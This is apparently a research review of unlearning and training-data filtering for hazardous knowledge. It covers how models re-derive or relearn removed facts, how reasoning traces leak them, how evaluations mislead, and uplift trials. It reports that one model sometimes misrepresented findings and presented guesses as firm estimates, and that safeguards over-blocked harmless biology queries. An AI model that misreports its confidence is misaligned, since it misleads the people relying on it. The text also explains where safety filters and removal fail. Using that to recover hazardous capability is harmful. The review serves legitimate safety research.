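A search helps only if someone has published the missing knowledge and nothing blocks the text from reaching the model. Without a search, a model can still acquire the knowledge in three ways. It may deduce a removed fact from facts it has kept. During training, it may combine hints from many documents to infer something that no single document states. Someone may also train it again on the missing material, which takes less data once the model has become more capable in general. The first two are re-derivation, because the model works the knowledge out, while the third is relearning, because the new training text contains it.

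### Deducing a fact from what the model has kept

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Camila Flores, an invented person whose child is Wyatt Ross. If a developer makes a model unlearn only that fact, it still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets both facts from the model can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child, assuming he is not her stepchild.

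Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross), and add rules that connect the triples. The rule in this example is

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that can be deduced from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A method "deeply unlearns" a fact if the fact lies outside the deductive closure of what the model retains. If the model no longer states the fact but the fact is still in the closure, the unlearning is superficial.

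A developer wants to block the deduction while removing as little as possible. For Camila, it would be enough to remove either her marriage or Wyatt's father along with the target fact, so more than one minimal set of removals can work. Wu and colleagues score a method against whichever minimal set it has come closest to removing in full:

recall = facts removed from the minimal set / all facts in the minimal set

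accuracy = facts kept outside the minimal set / all facts outside it

A perfect method scores 1 on both measures. The test data contain 700 facts about 100 invented people, 400 of them about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Preventing a model from deducing one fact can require removing more than ten facts. If the smallest set that must be removed has ten facts, an accuracy of 0.8 means the model has lost 138 of the 690 unrelated facts to forget one.

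None of the four methods that Wu and colleagues tried reached 0.8 on both accuracy and recall in any of four small models. The best was gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the target fact badly. On Llama2-7B, it had an accuracy of 0.77 at a recall of at least 0.8. It could remove the target fact alone without losing much else, so most of the damage came from continuing until the supporting facts were removed too. Wu and colleagues gave the methods only the target fact, so any removal of supporting facts was a side effect.

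Deduction cannot recover every fact in the same data. All 48 rules concern family relationships, and none yields a birth year. Wu and colleagues drew each child's birth year at random from a range that depends on the mother's. A model that has lost a person's birth year but retains the mother's can therefore narrow the answer to a range of years. The person's job may narrow it a little more, because the jobs in the data vary by decade. But the remaining facts do not determine the exact year, so even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

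### Removing the supporting facts too

If a developer knows which facts support the knowledge to be removed, an unlearning method can target those facts directly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can deduce it if it still knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

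The researchers searched each model for chains of facts like this one and discarded those that did not support the target. They then compared removing only the target facts, removing the targets and every supporting fact, and removing the targets and a "minimum cut" of supporting facts. The minimum cut is the set in which the model has the lowest total confidence, among all sets whose removal would break every chain. For Ron and Ginny, removing either of the two facts about Arthur breaks the chain, so the method removes the one the model has less confidence in.

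The table gives the results for gradient ascent on 100 targets. A chain counts as fully broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong, and as partly broken if the model only becomes less confident. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model and facts removed | Chains broken | Answers about nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
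| Qwen, targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, targets and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, none | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma, targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Removing all the supporting facts severely damaged Gemma, so its perfect score for broken chains does not count as a success. Its MMLU score fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, so a developer who checked general ability with that test alone would have missed the damage. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many of Gemma's chains intact.

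A cut also cannot break chains that the developer has not found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a full map of the books' facts found 2,794. The method became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a hazardous field contains far more than 200 facts. The field's supporting facts would also include a lot of ordinary biology that developers want to keep.

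### Questions that reach a fact indirectly

Both of these studies checked whether the premises of a deduction survive in the model, but didn't ask the model to make the deduction. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the altered models indirect questions. For example, after making a model forget that someone called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they could ask on which continent he held citizenship. They built questions around six forms of argument and measured forgetting as the percentage by which accuracy fell.

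The results varied widely with the form of the question. One method, applied to Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy by 59 percent on direct questions and 64 percent on simple chains of facts, but by only 35 percent on questions that a model can answer by elimination and 28 percent on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence. On the same model, RMU lowered accuracy by 81 percent on elimination questions but only 11 percent on backwards reasoning. A developer who tested only direct questions and simple chains could overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

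Some of the figures need caution. Accuracy on one type of question apparently rose by 55 percent after one method was applied, but Qian and colleagues describe the original models as more than 80 percent accurate, which would leave no room for such a rise.

A correct answer to an indirect question is also weak evidence that the model re-derived the forgotten fact. That fact is a step toward the answer in the citizenship example, whereas in the Camila Flores example it is the conclusion. A model that answers "Europe" may have guessed from the name, or it may still have "France" in its weights, which would mean that the method suppressed the fact without removing it.

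### Reasoning traces that reveal what the answer does not

Knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove can also appear in a reasoning model's trace. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. Another language model judged whether each trace leaked knowledge, which meant adding relevant information, ruling out a wrong option or pointing to the right one.

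| | 8-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, before and after RMU | 61.8% → 30.7% | 75.7% → 30.6% |
| Traces that leak knowledge, before and after RMU | 72.5% → 19.7% | 86.5% → 31.2% |

Judging by their final answers, both models seemed to have forgotten almost equally well, but the larger one leaked knowledge in nearly a third of its traces. Some leaks are minor. For example, ruling out one of four options raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 25 to 33 percent, which may be why so many leaking traces did not lead to correct answers. The experiment cannot show whether a leaking model remembered the information or worked it out again. Telling the models to skip their reasoning barely reduced the leaks.

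Wang, Fan and colleagues then extended RMU to also scramble the model's activations while the model reasons about the forgotten subject, and added a training term that protects mathematical reasoning. Leaks fell to 1 percent of traces in the smaller model and to zero in the larger one, while scores on a mathematics test fell by only 2 to 3 points.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, October 2026) casts doubt on that success. Maccoby and Wang used the same method to make reasoning models forget invented authors. On 95 to 100 percent of questions about those authors, an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning broke down into fragments, often repeated endlessly, so it never reached an answer. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) also reports that models altered this way produce gibberish. The 2025 grading scheme counted irrelevant text as successful forgetting, so it would have counted gibberish too.

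Maccoby and Wang's alternative does not change the model's weights. A small classifier reads the reasoning sentence by sentence. When it detects a forgotten fact, the software cuts off the reasoning, inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know, and lets the model continue. In their tests, no final answer leaked a forgotten fact, even when the questions were indirect, and the reasoning stayed coherent in almost every case. However, the method doesn't protect open-weight models, because it relies on software outside the model. Maccoby and Wang also acknowledge that the classifier may have difficulty detecting a leak spread over several sentences, which is the form a deduction would usually take.

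### Hints scattered through training data

Filtering could fail in a less visible way if a model pieces together a missing fact during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by further training GPT-3.5 on statements about an unnamed place, such as that "City 50337" is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. No statement identified the place, and all the known cities mentioned were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing.

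The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a food eaten in the unnamed city from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct food a 57 percent probability.

In other tasks, models learned the bias of a coin from single flips, or a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. They could often write a simple function such as x + 14, but they failed on more complicated ones and were only slightly better than a baseline at composing two functions. When the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

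Treutlein and colleagues considered the models of 2024 unlikely to infer missing knowledge in settings that matter for safety, because those would require much more complex inference. Their training sets also made the task easier than it would be in ordinary pre-training. The model was trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, all in a similar form and under one label. It already had a great deal of knowledge about Paris, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar city. A developer who filters out a hazardous subject tries to leave the model without any such existing concept.

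Later work found the ability still patchy in GPT-4o. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained it on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it sample conversations and asked for the chatbot's name. It could identify Pangolin, which always answers in German, but struggled with Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Seeing Axolotl's answers made the model less likely to give the right name.

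Chess provides stronger evidence, because nobody arranged the hints in advance. A player whose king is under attack (in check) must end the threat on the next move. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models only on games in which no check ever occurred. They then tested the models on pairs of positions with a king in check, comparing the same two moves in both positions. One move was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second, so a model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and fail every pair. The largest of these models, with 163 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 78 percent of pairs, compared with 93 to 97 percent for models trained on all games.

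The models had evidently learned about the king's safety from ordinary play, in which players may not move the king onto an attacked square or expose it to attack. When Marosi and Antal also removed training on those related positions, their estimate of how much the models learned about check from the rest of the data fell by 63 percent. Removing random positions lowered it by 19 or 33 percent. Filtering out every example of a skill can therefore leave much of the skill in place if the remaining data follow the same principles.

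### Relearning with less data

Marosi and Antal mainly asked how much data a model needs to learn a withheld skill once the data is restored. In most of their experiments, the relevant text stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict the tokens that make up the skill. This resembles the milder form of token-level filtering. They trained each model to a certain point, restored the missing training and counted the tokens it needed to reach a set level of skill. They compared this count with the number a new model of the same size would need from the start.

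| Withheld skill | Data needed, compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|
| Replying to check in chess, from the most advanced point of each training run | 0.1–0.8% |
| Naming capital cities, final versions of two 7-billion-parameter models | 1.1% and 1.8% |
| Predicting terms in Rust, a programming language, in a 7-billion-parameter model (half the gap to an unfiltered model) | 2.1% |

The chess figure rises to between 3.1 and 7.5 percent when it includes the steps needed to restart training, which contained none of the missing material. In a fourth area, models learned to write molecules as strings of characters without training on the digits that mark where a ring of atoms closes. One model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the digits were restored to training, the probability was 0.36.

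A well-trained model might learn anything faster than a new one, so Marosi and Antal added a control. They scrambled the correct replies to check by swapping move labels in a fixed way. A new model needed almost exactly as much data to learn this false rule as the real one, but models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much. For the capitals, the final checkpoint (a saved stage of training) needed 12 times as much data to learn a scrambled list as the true one, while a model trained from scratch needed only 1.3 times as much. Much of the saving in data was therefore specific to the real skill, which fits with what the models had learned elsewhere.

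The two 7-billion-parameter models needed less data to learn capitals as general training continued. When training on capitals returned at the first three of six checkpoints, neither model reached the target. At the last three, one model needed 15, 11 and then 1.8 percent of the data required to learn capitals from scratch, and the other needed 22, 12 and 1.1 percent.

Marosi and Antal predicted how much data a filtered model needs to reach a target level from how well an unfiltered model performs at the same stage of general progress. They measured how far the unfiltered model exceeds the target in logits, or units of log odds. One logit is roughly the difference between being right 50 and 73 percent of the time. In chess, when the unfiltered model is exactly at the target, the filtered model needs about 30 percent of the data that training from scratch would take. By their fitted rate,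 that falls to about 2 percent when the unfiltered model is one logit above the target, and to about 0.2 percent at two logits. The data needed also fell about tenfold per logit for web text, and about fourfold for molecular strings.

A model's score on the withheld skill was almost useless for predicting how fast it would relearn that skill. Among models that scored close to the minimum, the score correctly predicted which of two would relearn faster in 53 percent of pairs. The logit measure predicted this correctly in 85 percent.

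Filtering still held up better than unlearning. Chess models never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn to make them as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. Models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent largely recovered it within 12 steps of ordinary training that included no replies to check. The never-trained models barely changed under the same conditions.

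### How a gap can widen while its repair gets cheaper

Filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones as both improve, as Rathi and Radford found in medicine. It may seem odd that they also become easier to bring up to standard. Marosi and Antal derive the size of the gap from two quantities. If training keeps a fraction *f* of a skill's examples, the log odds of a correct response differ from those of a fully trained model by

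ln((*f* + τ) / (1 + τ))

Here τ is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to how much the skill's own examples teach. If *f* is zero, the filtered model's odds are τ/(1 + τ) of the fully trained model's. In chess, τ fell from about 0.155 early in training to about 0.0145 later, so the filtered model's odds fell from 13 percent of the fully trained model's to 1.4 percent. The fully trained model pulled ahead because it trained directly on the skill's examples, so the ratio could fall without the filtered model getting worse.

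The amount of training needed to repair a filtered model depends on how much it still has to learn. When in check, one chess model with 64 million parameters gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. But among the legal replies, its top choice was the move actually played almost as often as a fully trained model's was, so it mostly needed to learn to respond to the check. The first million tokens of restored training, under 1 percent of what a new model needs, moved a third of its probability away from the moves that ignored the check and left its ranking of the legal replies unchanged.

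Learning languages is similar. A student who learns Italian, Portuguese and French but never Spanish falls steadily behind a classmate who learns all four. But after three years, the student would need far fewer Spanish lessons than a beginner.

This pattern is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models resist further training. They trained their filtered models on about 300 million more tokens, which Marosi and Antal put at 0.055 percent of those models' original training. The Rust model's further training reached 13 percent of its original training. At that point 37 percent of its programs compiled, up from 18 percent, compared with 41 percent for an unfiltered model.

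### From family trees and chess to the laboratory

Deduction works well in Wu and colleagues' invented families because the rules have no exceptions. Generalisations in biology often have exceptions, and errors build up over a long argument. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being right, a ten-step argument has a 35 percent chance of being right throughout. A long mathematical argument can still be reliable because a model can check each step as it goes, but checking a step in a laboratory subject often requires an experiment.

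Many of the details that a practical procedure needs are also more like birth years than family relationships. For example, theory may suggest a range of temperatures at which a new alloy will harden properly, but someone has to find the best one by trial. A strong reasoner might save most of the work by cutting a hundred candidate temperatures to five, but a person with the right equipment still has to test those five. Re-deriving this kind of knowledge is a research project, and how difficult it is depends on materials, time and feedback as well as on the model's intelligence.

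Some practical skill may never have been written down. People learn to recognise a spoiled culture or a badly set instrument largely by handling many of them. Even a model trained on every available document would lack this unwritten skill. That gap limits what a user can do with any model, filtered or not, so it should not count as protection gained by removing knowledge.

Relearning one part of a skill may not bring back the rest. Marosi and Antal gave one chess model examples of replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. It became much better at answering those checks but no better at positions where the only legal reply was a block. Someone trying to restore a hazardous skill might likewise need examples of every part of it, including the parts that experts rarely describe.

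Relearning from a small percentage of the text is also possible only if that text is available. Rust code and chess games are plentiful, but O'Brien and colleagues expect good text on real hazards to be hard to collect. Even two percent of what a model would need from scratch could be more than anyone can find. It is also unclear whether the percentage needed to relearn a whole field keeps falling as models grow. In models with 20 million to 300 million parameters that had not learned astronomy, Rust or Chinese, closing half the gap usually took between 1.9 and 7.5 percent of the text on the subject that a new model would need, with no trend by model size.

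Of these experiments, the Rust one is the closest to a test in a hazardous field, since it withheld most of a subject and tested whether the model could produce something that works. But the model had seen plenty of code in other languages, and a programmer can use a compiler to check within seconds whether a program is valid. Virology shares much with the rest of biology, which may make it as easy as Rust to relearn in theory, but it has no equivalent of the compiler.

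## What the separation implies for hazard evaluation

After filtering or unlearning, a developer usually has a low WMDP score and must decide how dangerous the model still is. The score is hard to interpret because it means something different for a deliberately altered model than for an ordinary one.

### Hazard scores in ordinary models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far safety benchmarks actually measure general capability. They ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a medical exam. The largest component explained 70.8 percent of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score.

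The models' ranking on capability correlated with their ranking on WMDP at 0.875 for biology, 0.860 for cybersecurity and 0.811 for chemistry. (The paper prints these figures as negative because it counts a low WMDP score as safer.) The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average. A single benchmark is noisier than a component built from 12, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but WMDP clearly tracks general capability. Training compute predicted the biology ranking even better, at 0.911, which fits the suspicion that scale drives much of the general factor.

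Removing hazardous knowledge won't necessarily reduce a model's general ability. Extra text and computation usually raise scores for both, but unlearning changes a model in a different way, and its side effects depend on the method and the model.

*Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on two models with similar initial scores. One method trained the models to predict text about cyberattacks badly, while continuing ordinary training on text they were supposed to keep. Llama-3-8B's score on questions about cyberattacks fell from 62 to 17 percent, while its MMLU score fell only from 62 to 60 percent. Mistral-7B's cyberattack score fell almost as far, from 59 to 18 percent, but its MMLU score also fell from 59 to 23 percent. A correlation between the two scores across ordinary models could not have predicted both results.

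Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It can fairly compare two techniques for improving this match in one model. Across different language models, however, it correlates with accuracy at 0.955, so it mostly ranks them by how often they are right. Similarly, comparing WMDP scores before and after a change to one model can reveal a loss of hazardous knowledge, but comparing scores across different models mostly ranks them by capability.

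Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They don't consider WMDP prone to it, because a more capable model usually looks more dangerous on the benchmark.

A test of general ability is still useful alongside WMDP because it may indicate how easily a filtered model could regain hazardous knowledge. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, the better an unfiltered model was at a skill, the less data its filtered counterpart needed to relearn it. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, it would be easier to restore in a strong model that scores 25 percent on WMDP than in a weak one with the same score.

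### Scoring concepts separately

A total score also hides which parts of a subject a model has kept. Lang and colleagues borrowed a method from education, cognitive diagnosis, which estimates a student's mastery of each concept in a course. Their "students" were language models before, during and after unlearning. The concepts were 13 categories of attacker activity from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that security teams use. In outline, the method predicts each answer as

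chance of a right answer = σ(f((θ − β) × Q))

- θ is the model's mastery of each concept.
- β is the question's difficulty on each concept.
- Q is 1 for the concepts that the question tests and 0 for the others.
- f combines the results into one number, which can only rise as mastery rises, and σ turns that number into a probability.

Fitting this to the models' answers gives an estimate of θ, a profile of what each model still knows. Two altered versions of Llama-3-8B scored 56 and 57 percent overall, but one had lost mastery mainly in a single category, while the other had lost some in several. A third version scored 50 percent but had kept nearly all its mastery of reconnaissance, the stage when an attacker gathers information about a target.

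Lang and colleagues also report that the version that scored 17 percent overall was still proficient in one category. That finding is doubtful, because an overall score so far below chance suggests that the model was not answering normally.

The average of each profile correlated with the ordinary score at 0.93 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers fitted the model, so the profile adds little for someone who only wants to rank unlearning methods. It is more useful for finding what knowledge remains after unlearning. Lang and colleagues used it to choose a category for a second round of unlearning, which reduced the remaining knowledge but also slightly reduced general ability. The profile also matters for judging hazard, because a person who can already do most of a task may need help with only one part of it.

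The two versions with similar totals also scored only about 1.0 on a test of conversation, down from 5.6 for the original model. They could still answer many multiple-choice questions correctly, but a user would have got almost nothing from talking to them.

Cognitive diagnosis, like factor analysis, infers hidden abilities from answers, but the researchers decide in advance which concepts each question tests. The sample is also unusual because its models differ as a result of unlearning, while ordinary models differ largely because of scale. Lang and colleagues asked all their questions closed-book, so their results can't show whether unlearning affects recall differently from the use of supplied text.

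### What each kind of test can check

The worry about removal rests on three premises: reasoning and stored knowledge are separable, removal deletes the knowledge but not the reasoning, and the model can then use reasoning to retrieve or re-derive what is missing. The main types of hazard test address different parts of this argument.

| Test | What it measures | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
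| Closed-book questions | What the model can recall, deduce or guess without outside text | Whether removal lowered the knowledge a user can get directly |
| Open-book questions | Whether the model can use a text once it has it | Whether reasoning about the subject survived removal, and whether supplied text can replace lost knowledge in the easiest case |
| Tasks with tools | Whether the model can find material, combine it and act on it | Whether retrieval replaces lost knowledge in realistic conditions |
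| Human uplift trials | How much more people achieve with the model than without it | Whether the model's ability makes a practical difference |

These tests are informative about removal only if researchers also run them on an unaltered version of the model. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this when they tested Qwen3-8B before and after unlearning, with and without tools. If they had tested only the altered model with tools, they would have seen a high score without knowing whether the model had retrieved the facts or never lost them.

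Failure is ambiguous too. A model that fails a task with tools may lack background knowledge, search badly or reason badly.

Uplift trials are the closest to real misuse but the worst at identifying a cause. To measure the effect of removing knowledge, a trial would have to compare people using a filtered model with people using the same model without the filter. Most trials instead compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

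### What developers tested in 2026

Developers report hazard tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model had search and research tools even in tests of knowledge. This makes sense for a company that wants to know what a user could do with its product, but such scores can't isolate what the model knew from its weights. They would therefore be a poor test of whether knowledge had been removed.

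Anthropic also ran an uplift trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and ten people using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, made 6.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Mythos Preview working on its own made 4.0. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the average number of errors was well above 1.8, the level below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable.

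The groups were small and their conditions differed. In an earlier trial, people using the even older Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, perhaps because they could spread the work over four days instead of three. A difference of one error between groups is therefore weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, describes a wider range of tests. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long planning tasks in virology, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a set of virology questions with images it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, although this is not certain.

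Two other tasks in the card come close to separating reasoning from knowledge. In one, the model receives biological sequences with scores from an unnamed measurement and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design better ones. Knowledge of the field helps little because the model doesn't know what the scores mean. Mythos 5.1 did better at prediction than at least 90 percent of the 57 human specialists who tried the task, though they were told to spend no more than two or three hours on it.

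In the other task, the model is told that the sequences come from a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and it predicts which variants will assemble properly. Anthropic ran this with and without outside resources, such as a ready-made protein model. Even without them, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple use of the protein model. The card's label for this condition, "reasoning only", is misleading because the model was also using stored knowledge about such viruses.

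Anthropic also gave models eight reports from earlier attempts at the first task, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The runs with the reports also allowed 24 hours of tool use instead of two, and twice as many tokens. The improvement suggests that the model learns well from supplied text, but some of it may come from the extra time.

### Where the models fell short

Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could replace the few specialists needed to develop new weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this threshold because the model rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresents published findings and presents guesses as firm estimates. The experts who tested the model thought highly of its literature reviews. In biology, their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time.

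Most of these weaknesses concern reasoning and judgement, which limits what removing knowledge could add at the higher threshold. Knowledge matters more at the lower one. Anthropic argued in April that a model can't give significant help with known weapons unless it can bring together published information. Removing knowledge could make that harder for a model without search. But a safety case that depends on a model's poor judgement might not hold for the next model, and Anthropic had already called its decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

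A planning exercise with a beneficial goal suggests how much knowledge a model can supply to a person who lacks it. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the three generalist teams, though the specialists scored slightly higher and noticed a trade-off that the model missed. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

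In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar figures from Anthropic's November card. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in the time without Mythos 5.2, and in another 14 of 16 did. These are the participants' own estimates, since the exercises did not test them without the model. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but doubted that this way of testing would give advance warning of a model that did.

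OpenAI uses a different scale. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI treated all three models as "High" in biological and chemical risk and added safeguards to match. OpenAI (2026) later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level.

### Trials with novices

People without training might benefit most from a model and might also be the easiest to stop. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

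O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model adds little if a person could run the same search. Zhang's control group could search the internet freely and still did much worse than the group using models, so access to information was evidently not enough. The trial doesn't show whether the models helped because of their stored knowledge or their skill at working with information. A filter would reduce the benefit if it came from stored knowledge, but might barely affect it if it came from skill.

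Laboratory work may be different, since language models did not make novices more capable in Active Site's 2025 study. Trials of this kind take so long that several new models can appear before one is finished and analysed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned novices to use either language models or only the internet for five laboratory tasks, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

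### The case for removal

Removing knowledge from a model can be justified if it makes misuse slower, more expensive or more likely to fail, even if the knowledge can be restored. For a filtered model that runs offline, the closed-book score is a fairly good guide to the hazard, because the user has only the weights and whatever documents are at hand. Connecting the model to a search engine could restore much of what it lacks, but the user would have to know what to look for or the model would have to work it out.

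Removal may be particularly effective against novices. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Many novices would probably also struggle to retrain a model or assemble a collection of technical papers. They are also poorly placed to notice mistakes. Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. If a filtered model gives fluent but false answers, as some of Rathi and Radford's did on medicine, a novice may follow them.

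Even a partial loss of knowledge can matter in a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has 18 critical steps, as in Anthropic's protocol trial, and a person using a model has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right is 40 percent. If removing knowledge from the model lowers the chance at each step to 90 percent, the chance of getting them all right falls to 15 percent. Real steps are not independent, and a person may be able to repeat a failed one, so the true effect could be much smaller.

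Removal also still offers some protection after the developer loses control of the model. Anthropic's protections for Mythos 5.1 include classifiers that screen requests in real time, restrictions on who can bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the weights. If someone stole the weights, the classifiers and access restrictions would no longer apply, but the thief would still have to supply any knowledge the model had never learned.

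### The case against relying on it

Critics mostly object to relying on knowledge removal, not to using it. Barez and colleagues think unlearning is best suited to privacy, where a developer can identify the data to remove. Hazardous capabilities are harder to target because they are spread more widely across a model. Barez and colleagues think evaluators should check whether a model can rebuild a capability from what remains after unlearning, which current tests do poorly.

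They also argue that removing knowledge can weaken other protections. A model that knows nothing about security flaws may write code that contains them, or fail to recognise a dangerous request. People who defend computer systems need the same knowledge, so whether it is harmful depends on who uses it. A single set of weights cannot make that knowledge available only to some users without a further control on access.

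The strongest practical worry is that a closed-book result can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Better software for searching and checking answers could increase what a filtered model can do, much as new software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The risk is most serious for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

If a better search tool or a more careful check raises the chance of success at each step of the 18-step procedure from 90 back to 95 percent, it cancels the whole benefit of removing the knowledge. An evaluator who had treated the lower figure as a fixed property of the model would then have given false assurance. This is more likely in subjects where the missing details can be found or checked.

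### Controlling access and filtering requests

Barez and colleagues favour controls that depend on who is asking and why. Anthropic now does something like this by offering the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to choose between removing knowledge for everyone and leaving it available to everyone.

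When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, and acknowledges that some of the queries were harmless. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce such mistakes, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A developer that had filtered too much biology out of its training data could not have corrected the mistake so quickly.

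Filters on requests also let some high-risk requests through. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99 percent of safe biology prompts but refused only 66 percent of high-risk ones, whereas the best-performing models refused more than 90 percent. If the developer has also filtered the training data, a request that gets past the request filter reaches a model that knows less.
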